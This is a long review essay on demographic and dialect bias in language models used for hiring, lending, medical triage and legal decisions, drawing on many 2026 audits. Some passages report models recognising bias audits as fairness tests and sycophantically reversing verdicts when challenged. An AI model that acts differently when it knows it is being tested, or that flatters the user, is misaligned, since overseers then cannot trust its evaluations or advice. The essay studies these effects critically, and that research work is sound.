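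A gap in favour of a historically disadvantaged group is still unequal treatment, and it can be large enough to matter legally. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about a quarter of applicants, roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, a gap of 5.8 points. The men's acceptance rate was 0.79 times the women's, just under the four-fifths line. Gao and colleagues mention a case in which such figures could become evidence. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

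The last column of the table shows that GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Its average gap is still close to zero because 871 of those pairs favored the white name and 904 favored the Black one. Some of these differences are probably ordinary instability, since a model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. But the balance across races doesn't help an applicant whom the model rejects under one name and would have accepted under another.

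### How post-training can enlarge a bias

Gao and colleagues could only guess at the role of post-training, because they compared finished models that differ in many other ways. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten post-trained models with earlier versions that had only been pre-trained. Each pair has the same network design, so the differences between them come from post-training, though the comparison can't show which part of it is responsible.

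The full study covered 29 models and 177 occupations that together account for nearly half of American employment. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates for a job. The candidates differed in education, experience, grades and skills. Each résumé also stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. Because these details varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

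Taken together, the 20 post-trained models would choose a woman over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100 (odds 13% better than even). They would choose a Black candidate over an equally qualified white one about 52 times in 100, and a disabled candidate over an equally qualified one without a disability about 48 times in 100. Every model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but the models disagreed on disability.

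Human employers have a worse record on race and disability. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 169 field experiments in which Black candidates got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates, and disabled candidates got 41% fewer than those without a disability. Women got 4% more positive responses than men.

The next table shows what post-training changed in the ten matched comparisons. The weights are in log odds, so a small weight such as 0.10 means about 10% higher odds of being chosen. The last column converts each demographic weight into months of work experience by dividing it by the weight the same models gave to a year of experience.

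| Difference between candidates | Weight before | Weight after | Increase | Worth in months of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not man | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% | 3.3 before, 3.8 after |
| Black, not white | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% | 2.4 before, 2.9 after |
| Disabled, not non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% | 4.4 before, 2.6 after |
| One more year of experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 326% | |
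| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 352% | |

Before post-training, the models chose almost at random. They could continue a text but were poor at following an instruction to pick the better candidate, so nothing on the résumé had much influence. Post-training taught them to use the résumé, including its demographic block, so a model can become both better at judging qualifications and more biased. If training quadruples the weight a model gives every item on the résumé, its preference between two equally qualified people of different races or genders also grows, even though race and gender matter no more relative to experience than before.

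Most of the change looks like this general sharpening. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat faster than the weights on qualifications, so post-training did tilt decisions further in their favour, by the equivalent of about half a month of experience for each group. The penalty for disability grew more slowly than the weights on qualifications. Wang and colleagues are right that post-training worsened a disabled candidate's chances against an equally qualified rival, but the candidate would need less extra experience than before to offset the penalty. The percentages in the table are correct, but on their own they make the shift look larger than it is.

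These results also cast doubt on the common account that pre-training instils society's prejudices and post-training removes them. The models already favoured women and Black candidates slightly before post-training, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model that favoured white names, had itself been post-trained. The models compared here are newer, so the results can't establish what happened in 2023, but raw internet text is clearly not the only possible source of bias.

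To find out why disability fared differently, Wang and colleagues examined Olmo-3, the only model family in their study with fully public training data. They used other language models to sort 110,295 examples from the safety part of its post-training data and checked samples of the results against human labels. Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, not far below race at 5.1% and gender at 5.8%. The gap was larger in content that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

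The researchers then changed one demographic label on a résumé and measured how far this pushed the larger Olmo-3 model's internal activations towards choosing that candidate. In the final layer, post-training had raised the effect of the labels for women and Black candidates and slightly lowered the effect of the disability label. This matches the models' choices, but it doesn't prove that the training examples caused them. A direct test would be to add more material about disability, repeat the post-training and check whether the disability penalty shrinks.

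The penalty may also depend on how much other information the model has about a candidate. Résumés that listed no work experience also lacked the descriptions from which a model could infer skills, and post-training made models harsher on women and on Black and disabled candidates with such résumés. Wang and colleagues compare this to statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses beliefs about a person's group to fill gaps in what they know about the person.

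### An audit that found no clear bias

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked whether audits disagree because they pose the question in different formats. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3.

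For each field, the researchers took 12 profiles and paired each with 40 names that signal race and gender. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four profiles with ties allowed. In each field and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's, for a total of 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 tests would produce about two false positives even if there were no real differences, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After this correction, none of the 36 differences was statistically significant.

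A null result is hard to interpret without knowing how small a gap the researchers could have detected. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, pooled over the five models, the smallest gap they could reliably detect was about 0.47 percentage points, which is smaller than most of the significant gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit. Rankings were less precise, especially in triage, where a group could have lost almost a quarter of a position without the researchers reliably detecting it. When they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings, they recovered one of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish the two smallest, 0.10 and 0.05, from zero.

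The ratings show a faint sign of the pattern found in other audits. In hiring, profiles with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale than the same profiles with white names, and the lending result was nearly identical. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction. Vohra and Ravikiran sensibly describe the hiring difference as below their threshold rather than zero.

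The order of the list affected rankings about as much as anything about the candidates' identity. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 in standardised units. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 in the same units, but the data are not sufficient to establish that the order effect is larger. An employer can deal with the order effect by shuffling the list and asking the model again. If the list is sorted by something that correlates with group, such as surname or neighbourhood, favouring the top of the list would also favour some groups over others. Wang and colleagues found almost no order effect on average when models chose between two candidates, but averaging over 20 models could hide effects in opposite directions.

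Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models recognised the audit. When all four candidates in a ranking differed only in name, every model ranked them equally every time. The researchers then showed each model the request it had been given and asked what the request was for. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" 100% of the time when given a list of options, and described it that way 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

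The study doesn't show that the models ranked candidates equally because they recognised a fairness test. They also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and called those requests fairness tests just as often. They may have ranked the four profiles equally because the profiles were nearly identical and the instructions allowed ties. Such a test can't reveal a preference, yet it is the most obvious one for a cautious buyer to run. The researchers got usable rankings only by mixing the names among profiles of different quality. The models then explicitly identified the test just 2% of the time. They never did so for single profiles, the format that Gao and colleagues used, which makes it less likely that recognising a test explains the reversal in hiring.

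The null result suggests that, for these five models, these short invented profiles and these names, a Black name probably changes the average hiring decision by no more than about half a percentage point. This may not hold for other signs of group membership, such as dialect or a stated disability, or for a differently worded prompt. The result also doesn't measure whether the models make more mistakes for one group than another, because nobody knows which of the invented applicants would have done the job well.

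Developers' own reports give little help to a buyer with a particular use in mind. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the five models, that the model performs similarly to earlier Claude models on prompts about bias and integrity, but an employer can't use that comparison to work out how much callback rates would differ between groups of applicants.

### Why the audits disagree

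Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Qwen3.5-397B is in both of the audits that used names. In the larger one, it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Among pairs in which the two names got different decisions, 792 favoured the Black name and 543 the white name. In the smaller one, Vohra and Ravikiran asked each model for 480 yes-or-no hiring decisions, 120 for each race. One changed decision would move a group's rate by 0.83 points, so a 1.04-point gap in Qwen's results would have amounted to about one applicant. Pooling the five models makes the estimate more precise but can hide a bias that only one or two of them have. The audit also used only 12 profiles, so few may have been borderline enough for a name to change the decision.

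The task can also reverse the result for a single model. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women more often than for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model and four others to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 a year more for the men. All five models gave men higher salaries on average, by 1% to 3%.

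These versions differed in wording as well as names. The women's résumés used words such as "understanding" and the men's used words such as "technical", which accounted for much of the gap. When Keita and colleagues kept the wording the same in 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The two results for GPT-4o-mini can both be right. A company that used it for both screening and salary offers might interview more women and then offer them less.

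Audits also signal group membership in different ways. Wang and colleagues stated race outright, while the other two hiring audits relied on names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) instead added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, so that each résumé suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Across 18 models, Chinese men most often came first, and Malay and Indian candidates tended to come last. The researchers accept that some of the activities might have been relevant to a job, but in a smaller test with four models, where only the language differed, the Chinese version still won most often.

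This doesn't directly contradict the American audits, because the groups and the labour market differ, but it shows that a preference for minorities in tests with American names may not carry over to other countries and cues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts that compared different cues for the same group. The cues' effects on the models' responses only partly overlapped, and the choice of cue could reverse the direction of the measured bias.

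The rest of the prompt can change the size of a bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small open models the same candidates with two versions of each job posting. One version stressed equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The models rated how strongly they would recommend the job to each candidate on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive posting | "Cultural fit" posting | Change |
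|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the effect of the "cultural fit" wording as a penalty on non-white candidates, because their scores fell furthest. But white candidates had the lowest average score under both versions. The wording shrank Black candidates' advantage over white candidates from 1.29 points to 0.09, so an audit that used only that wording would have found the models almost neutral between the two groups. Realistic detail about an employer can also have the opposite effect, revealing a bias that a bare test prompt misses.

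### Medicine and lending

A recent audit of pain treatment also found no statistically significant bias. American doctors give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than white patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on 56 short cases, changing only the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or signalled by a name. The newest model was Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026. The models estimated each patient's pain and decided whether to give an opioid. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

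The evidence is stronger for the pain estimates than for the opioid decisions. In 237 of 238 comparisons on the 50 clinician-written cases, any difference in estimated pain was smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. In the first part of the study, the opioid results were too imprecise to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

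Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when given the same prompt again. Many audits skip this step and so risk counting ordinary instability as bias. In their earlier audit of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed between 10% and 44% of answers, depending on the model. Another study they cite found that models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers repeated the request. A high rate of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the changes go in one direction or occur more often than they do when the same prompt is repeated.

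Pain may also be an unusually favourable case. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) cites research in which social and demographic descriptions of patients shifted models' care recommendations at scale. Young and Matthews mention a test of twelve models on medical exam questions, where accuracy differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) found that adding even one well-meant sentence about equity to medical questions led models to attribute characteristics to patients that the case did not mention. Across the 47 models tested, a small share of these additions turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

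In lending, a model's explanation may be biased as well as its decision. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open models on real American mortgage applications, varying whether the property was in a mostly white or a mostly minority neighbourhood, in 267,936 evaluations. The models' reasons for refusal matched those of real lenders poorly, and the match was often slightly worse for minority neighbourhoods. Some of the disparity was in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason. An audit that counted only approvals would miss this disparity, and an applicant given "Other" as the reason has nothing specific to dispute or correct.

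## Language models given legal tasks

Courts mostly use language models for supporting work, such as summarising documents and transcribing hearings, and this work can introduce bias into a case even when no one asks the model for a verdict. Researchers, however, have mostly tested models that rate speakers, set damages or decide appeals in simulations. In those tests, models from 2024 and 2025 rated African American English less favourably than Standard American English, and better advocates swayed every model that acted as a judge. There is little evidence about tools in real use, and 38 of the 45 justice tools in a 2026 British review had no public evaluation.

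### What courts use the models for

Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes how some of them use it. In September 2025, a tax judge became the first to acknowledge using it in a published decision. The judge had Copilot summarise the parties' documents but did all the evaluating personally. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has used Copilot to look for inconsistencies in draft judgments. Other judges use AI to transcribe hearings, or to check whether details in an anonymised judgment could together identify someone. In criminal justice, Northumbria University counted 70 AI tools in use, on trial or under development in England and Wales, including some that draft witness statements.

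Each of these tasks shapes what the decision-maker reads, even though none of them produces a verdict. Suppose a model summarises the shoplifter's file for the bail judge, and mentions that he missed a court date last year but leaves out a letter explaining that his bus broke down. Every sentence in the summary is true, yet he looks less reliable than he does in the full file. If the model left out such explanations more often for defendants with certain names or addresses, that would be unequal treatment, and checking summaries for false statements would not reveal it. Someone would have to compare many summaries with the original files and count the omissions by group.

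The UK Home Office tried out a GPT-4 tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and a search assistant for information about applicants' home countries. According to Sargeant, the tools reportedly produced inaccurate output in about 9% of cases. The trials included too few cases for the Home Office's researchers to analyse bias by group, so they couldn't tell whether the errors affected some nationalities or language groups more than others. The Home Office still planned a full rollout for January 2026. Neither tool can make a decision, but an official who reads a summary instead of the transcript will find it hard to notice what the summary omits.

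Errors can also start before the summary. Sargeant notes that speech recognition software sometimes invents text and may handle some accents and dialects less reliably than mainstream speech. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) also cites research in which language models routinely distorted the sentiment of text in African American Language. A model that turned a witness's spoken account into a formal statement could make the same mistake, for example by making a frightened witness sound hostile. Letting the witness read the draft before signing would help, but less for someone who struggles with formal English.

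Some scholars propose having models recommend outcomes or decide cases. Sargeant describes a 2026 study by Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo in which a language model favoured the prosecution however the researchers framed the facts. If this bias were the same for every defendant, it would pass a paired audit, but it would do the most harm to the groups that police and prosecutors bring to court most often.

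### Asking a model what a word means

American judges often interpret a statute or contract by the ordinary meaning of its words, which they usually look up in dictionaries. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, suggested language models as another source. One question in Snell v. United Specialty Insurance was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion agreeing with the result, describing how he had asked chatbots the question.

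Newsom argued that models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, so their answers are some evidence of how people use words. He added that models can take context into account, whereas a judge using a dictionary has to choose among several listed senses, and that they are cheap for anyone to consult, unlike surveys. He wanted judges to treat the answers as one aid among several and to make the decision themselves.

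He also acknowledged the objection that the training text may underrepresent how some groups speak. There is good evidence for this. Haq and Saldías cite estimates that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and report that developers' quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. The "ordinary" meaning a model gives may therefore be the one used by people who write a lot of standard English online. This probably matters little for "landscaping", but it could matter a great deal when deciding whether a slang phrase in a text message was a threat.

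Dasha Pruss, a philosopher, and Jessie Allen, a legal scholar, object to the whole project. They argue that a judge can't settle what a law means by measuring how people use words, because choosing between plausible meanings involves value judgments. A chatbot's answer can make such a choice look like a neutral finding. This is a strong argument against letting the answer decide the case, but it's weaker against Newsom's more modest proposal, since a judge can also use a dictionary to hide such a choice.

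Unlike a dictionary, a chatbot may give a different answer when someone asks again. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave 20 model set-ups the facts and central question of difficult appeals. Depending on the set-up, the model gave its most common answer between 71% and 97% of the time. Those were whole cases on which real judges had disagreed, so questions about a single word might produce steadier answers. In a second concurrence later in 2024, on the phrase "physically restrained", Newsom sensibly dealt with the problem by asking several models the same question repeatedly. The wording varied, but the answers largely agreed. A judge who asks only once can't know whether the reply was typical. Repetition doesn't help with gaps in the training text, though, because a model can be consistently wrong about a dialect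 that rarely appears there.

### Dialect as a hidden cue

The best-known evidence that dialect can affect a language model's judgment is a 2024 study in *Nature* by Hofmann and colleagues. They adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. Without mentioning race, they gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English, which in some experiments had the same meaning, and asked what kind of person would say each one. The models linked the African American English texts to more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty".

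The researchers also set up two hypothetical trials that gave the models almost no information about the defendant except something the defendant had said. The models had to convict or acquit in one trial, and sentence a murderer to life in prison or death in the other. They chose conviction and death more often when the defendant spoke African American English.

When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, the same models gave comparatively positive descriptions. Haq and Saldías note that the gap between these overt statements and the models' harsher covert judgments was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback. This may be because post-training taught the models what not to say about a named group but did not remove their associations with its dialect. If so, asking a model for its views on race is a poor way to check it for bias.

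The trial results are harder to apply to a court. The models were given one remark and no evidence about the crime, so they had little to go on except the way the defendant talked. No judge would convict someone on that basis. The experiments show that the association exists and can affect a verdict, but not how much it would matter in a file with witness statements, a criminal record and video of the shop.

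Later work suggests that the association persists in newer models than those Hofmann and colleagues tested. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and crowd workers' rewrites of them in Standard American English. Three models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one the researchers call GPT-4.0-mini) scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. In one condition the model received each tweet alone, and in the other it received both versions together.

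The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models received one tweet at a time, the standard version scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. Many of the gaps were small, but for "articulation" they ranged from 0.59 to 0.69.

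The gaps generally grew when the models received both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's rose by 52% on average and were large for every trait except determination. Courts make such comparisons when two witnesses contradict each other or two parents dispute custody. A model asked to summarise both accounts in one prompt might therefore show more bias than an audit of single statements would predict. This is a guess, because the models rated traits, not credibility. The effect also isn't universal, since additional Llama models showed weaker bias in unlabelled side-by-side comparisons than Llama-3.1-8B did.

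When Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect each tweet was in, the side-by-side gaps grew for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. They say this result contradicts Hofmann and colleagues. But both findings may be right, because Kondapally and colleagues' label named a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group. A model could have learned to speak well of Black people and still treat "African American Vernacular English" as a label for unsophisticated writing.

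Formality may explain part of the gap. Crowd workers who rewrite casual tweets in standard English often tidy them too, and tidier text could score higher for "articulation" and "sophistication" in any dialect. That explanation works less well for scores for laziness or stupidity.

Dialect had some advantages for users in a sentence-completion task. Haq and Saldías collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, which they asked to complete Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others didn't state the user's identity but were written in African American English or Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore. The models refused more often when the user said "I'm Black", but almost never refused requests in dialect. Their answers to dialect requests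 were also slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative, particularly about politics and religion.

Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect requests with the help of a language model and did not recruit native speakers, so the results apply to a few conspicuous dialect markers rather than natural speech. They still suggest that dialect bias varies by task, so a court could not rely on a single measurement. A person who asks a legal chatbot for help in African American English might get a fuller answer than someone who states their race, but might seem less intelligent when another model summarises what they wrote.

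It is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still show dialect bias, because neither of these studies included them. The hiring audits don't resolve this, because most of them signalled race with names or stated it outright. A model could favour an applicant with a Black name and still mark down the same applicant's way of writing.

### Sympathy and prestige

A verdict can also depend on features of a case that have little to do with race. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested for the virtuous victim effect, which is the tendency to think someone is a better person because somebody harmed them, and the halo effect, in which an impressive job or employer influences unrelated judgments. Liu changed one detail at a time in short invented cases and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5,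 Instant and Thinking. The benchmarks come from earlier research on people.

| Comparison | Human benchmark | Models that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character of a student whose iPad a classmate broke, compared with the same student before any harm (9-point scale) | +0.5 points | +0.5 to +1.9 points |
| Moral character of an assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy, compared with one who had not | −0.9 points | No difference (two models) |
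| Damages against a prestigious employer, compared with an ordinary one | 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| Sentence for a doctor who embezzled, compared with a receptionist | 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| Likelihood of a death sentence with an expert witness from Ohio State, compared with Yale (10-point scale) | +1.5 points | +0.1 to +0.6 points |

Liu concludes that the models were more sympathetic to victims than people are and somewhat less impressed by prestige. The first conclusion fits the iPad case, in which no model showed a smaller effect than the human benchmark. The assault case is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini gave no usable answers about the victim who had never consented, so only the two versions of ChatGPT allow a comparison between the two victims. Both versions gave both victims 9 out of 9, the top of the scale,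 so the test could easily have missed a difference.

The samples are also small. Liu kept at most ten valid answers per model for each version of a case, and Claude gave none for the embezzlement and death-sentence questions. Answers varied widely between runs, with Gemini's awards against employers ranging from $20 million to $325 million and ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranging from 3 to 9 out of 10. Ten answers that vary this much can't establish a difference of 0.1 or even 0.6 points. Since the human figures come from separate studies with other cases and participants, the evidence that models are fairer than people is only suggestive. The variation between runs is the more useful finding for a court, because a defendant gets a single answer rather than an average of ten.

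### Models as judges

*Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (Scottish Legal News, June 2026) reports on an experiment by Oisin Suttle, a lawyer at Maynooth University, and David Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin. They started from the premise that argument must be able to change a judge's mind, or hearings would be pointless, but that the result shouldn't depend on which side has the cleverer lawyer.

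Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in each one, which indicated that competent lawyers could reach either answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and named the winner. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, in about 24,000 trials.

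Each advocate argued for either side at random, so a judge who ignored advocacy would let each one win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability as the distance from that even split:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates who faced each other n times. If one wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, p is 0.25. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

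The table shows five of the set-ups. The last two columns come from follow-up tests. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they had the model decide the case without any argument, then gave it an argument for the opposite result in a fresh prompt.

| Judge model | Strongest advocate's wins against the weakest | Results that changed when the order was reversed | Results that changed after a one-sided argument |
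|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the follow-up tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The last two columns suggest that GPT-5-nano couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, because it usually changed its answer when the order changed and accepted almost any argument presented alone. The first column alone would make it look like the most independent judge, so a court that tested only for resistance to skilled advocates might buy the worst model in the table. The large commercial models look better, since they seem to form a view of the case and mostly keep to it.

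Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when given only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. A judge who asks a chatbot for its view and then objects creates much the same situation, so the chatbot's agreement at that point is poor evidence that the judge was right.

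Being open to persuasion isn't always a fault, because a better advocate may raise better legal points. To test whether legal content mattered, the researchers had an advocate model argue against itself, giving only one side the arguments lawyers had made in the real case. The better-informed side won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin, so legal content had some influence. But the judging models may also have responded to things a lawyer would not value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates' judgments are a weak standard, however, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

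The experiment's biggest gap is that no human judges took part, so it can't show that models are more persuadable than the people they might assist. Human tribunals may be persuadable too. Sargeant cites an analysis of 1,208 age discrimination decisions by British employment tribunals, in which 46.5% of claimants with lawyers won, compared with 34.7% of all claimants. Lawyers may choose stronger cases, which would explain some of the difference.

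The order effect is harder to defend, because the facts and arguments stayed the same and no rule of law makes the outcome depend on which side comes first in a prompt. Even the most consistent model changed its answer in about one in nine cases. The rate in ordinary cases could be quite different, because these cases were unusually close and the researchers ran this test only with the most mismatched pair of advocates. A court could at least run every case in both orders and disregard the model's answers whenever they differed.

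Neither persuadability nor sensitivity to order is a bias against a group, and Suttle and Lillis didn't test whether the parties' race or sex made any difference. Persuadability would become a group bias in practice if members of one group more often had weak lawyers or none. People without legal training also tend to leave out what a model needs to know. Sargeant describes a study of 3,847 questions to a Czech legal chatbot, 70% of which contained no facts about the user's situation. People with these disadvantages would probably lose more cases if a persuadable model decided them, even though it judged every argument by the same standard.

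### What is known about tools in use

All the verdicts and ratings above come from simulations, which can show that a model is capable of a bias but not how often that bias changes a real decision. Real files are longer, the court's software supplies its own instructions, and a person reads the output before acting on it. Any of these differences could reduce or increase the bias.

In her review, Sargeant looked for evidence about real use in the UK, mainly in administrative, civil and family justice. She mapped 45 tools, of which 27 were live, 12 were pilots and 6 were exploratory. She reports in the accompanying policy brief that only seven had any public evaluation. Some of the other 38 may have had unpublished internal evaluations. Criminal justice was outside the review's main scope, so these figures are not a count of tools that influence bail or sentencing.

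Existing evaluations mostly measure whether a tool helps the staff who use it, often by asking them how much time they saved. Sargeant found no UK study of how an AI-assisted process affected the people whose cases went through it, or of whether the effects differed between groups. A court or ministry that calls these tools fair is therefore relying on something other than public data, though the lack of studies is not evidence that the tools are biased.

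Research on other models can't easily fill the gap. The dialect studies relied largely on open models, while British justice bodies mostly use commercial ones: Copilot in the courts, GPT-based tools at the Home Office, and Claude in an advice tool at the charity Citizens Advice. Outsiders can test how a commercial model behaves but can't inspect its weights or training data. Suppliers also change the models and their instructions frequently, so a good test result may not apply to later versions.

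More data from real cases would help, but would not always show whether a difference between groups is a bias. Sargeant describes an analysis by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta of 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions, in which different statistical tests of fairness gave conflicting results. None of the tests could separate differences that the law justified from those it did not. Summaries are easier to check than decisions because they can be compared with an original. Once the Home Office has used its asylum tool on enough interviews, reviewers could compare a sample of summaries with their transcripts and count the errors and omissions for each language and nationality.

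## Correcting bias from outside the model: instructions, redaction and written reasons

A court or employer that rents a language model can't retrain it, but it can change what the model reads and what the model has to write before answering. Telling a model to ignore race and sex nearly removed the measured bias in short test scenarios, but similar instructions left gaps of up to about 15 percentage points in longer, more realistic prompts. Deleting names stops a model from reacting to names, but the model can still react to a college or a language. Asking for written reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias, and the reasons don't reveal the bias that remains. Most of this evidence comes from hiring tests on models from 2024 and 2025, so it applies less directly to courts and to the newest models.

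### Instructions in short scenarios

In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 2 made different decisions about people of different races, sexes and ages. They used short scenarios in which someone asks for, say, a loan, a job offer or parole. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, describe the set as 70 texts of about 120 words, each with arguments for and against the request. Claude 2 favoured some minority groups, including African Americans. When Tamkin and colleagues added an instruction not to use demographic information, the differences between groups nearly disappeared.

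This result was encouraging because the correction takes only a few sentences, but it didn't fully hold for other models. Huijzer and Chen adapted the same scenarios for the Netherlands and gave 151,200 versions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in English and Dutch. Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans. The researchers tried several instructions, including explicit rules of equality, a reminder of how much the decision could affect someone's life, and a request to act as an expert in unbiased decisions.

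The best instruction reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27% on average. This measure is demanding because the gap stays wide if even one group remains disfavoured. In English, GPT-4o became less biased with every instruction, but GPT-3.5 did not. An instruction that almost removes one model's bias may therefore remove only a quarter of another's, even in the same scenarios.

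### The same instructions in realistic prompts

The best-known evidence against relying on instructions comes from Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They used names and pronouns in 120 real résumés for IT jobs to present each applicant as Black or white and as a man or a woman. The model, acting as a screening agent, decided whether to interview each applicant.

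Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The first was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, from Tamkin and colleagues, was to discriminate neither against disadvantaged groups nor in their favour. The third was for the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a three-paragraph statement of fair hiring principles.

With short prompts, the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and the job's location. The table shows the results with details about Meta. Each number is the Black applicants' interview rate minus the white applicants' rate, in percentage points.

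| Instruction | Mistral Small 24B, short prompt | Mistral Small 24B, Meta details | Claude Sonnet 4, Meta details | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta details | GPT-4o, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 0.0 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| No discrimination in either direction | 1.8 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Check hidden assumptions | 0.9 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Fair hiring principles | 5.1 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
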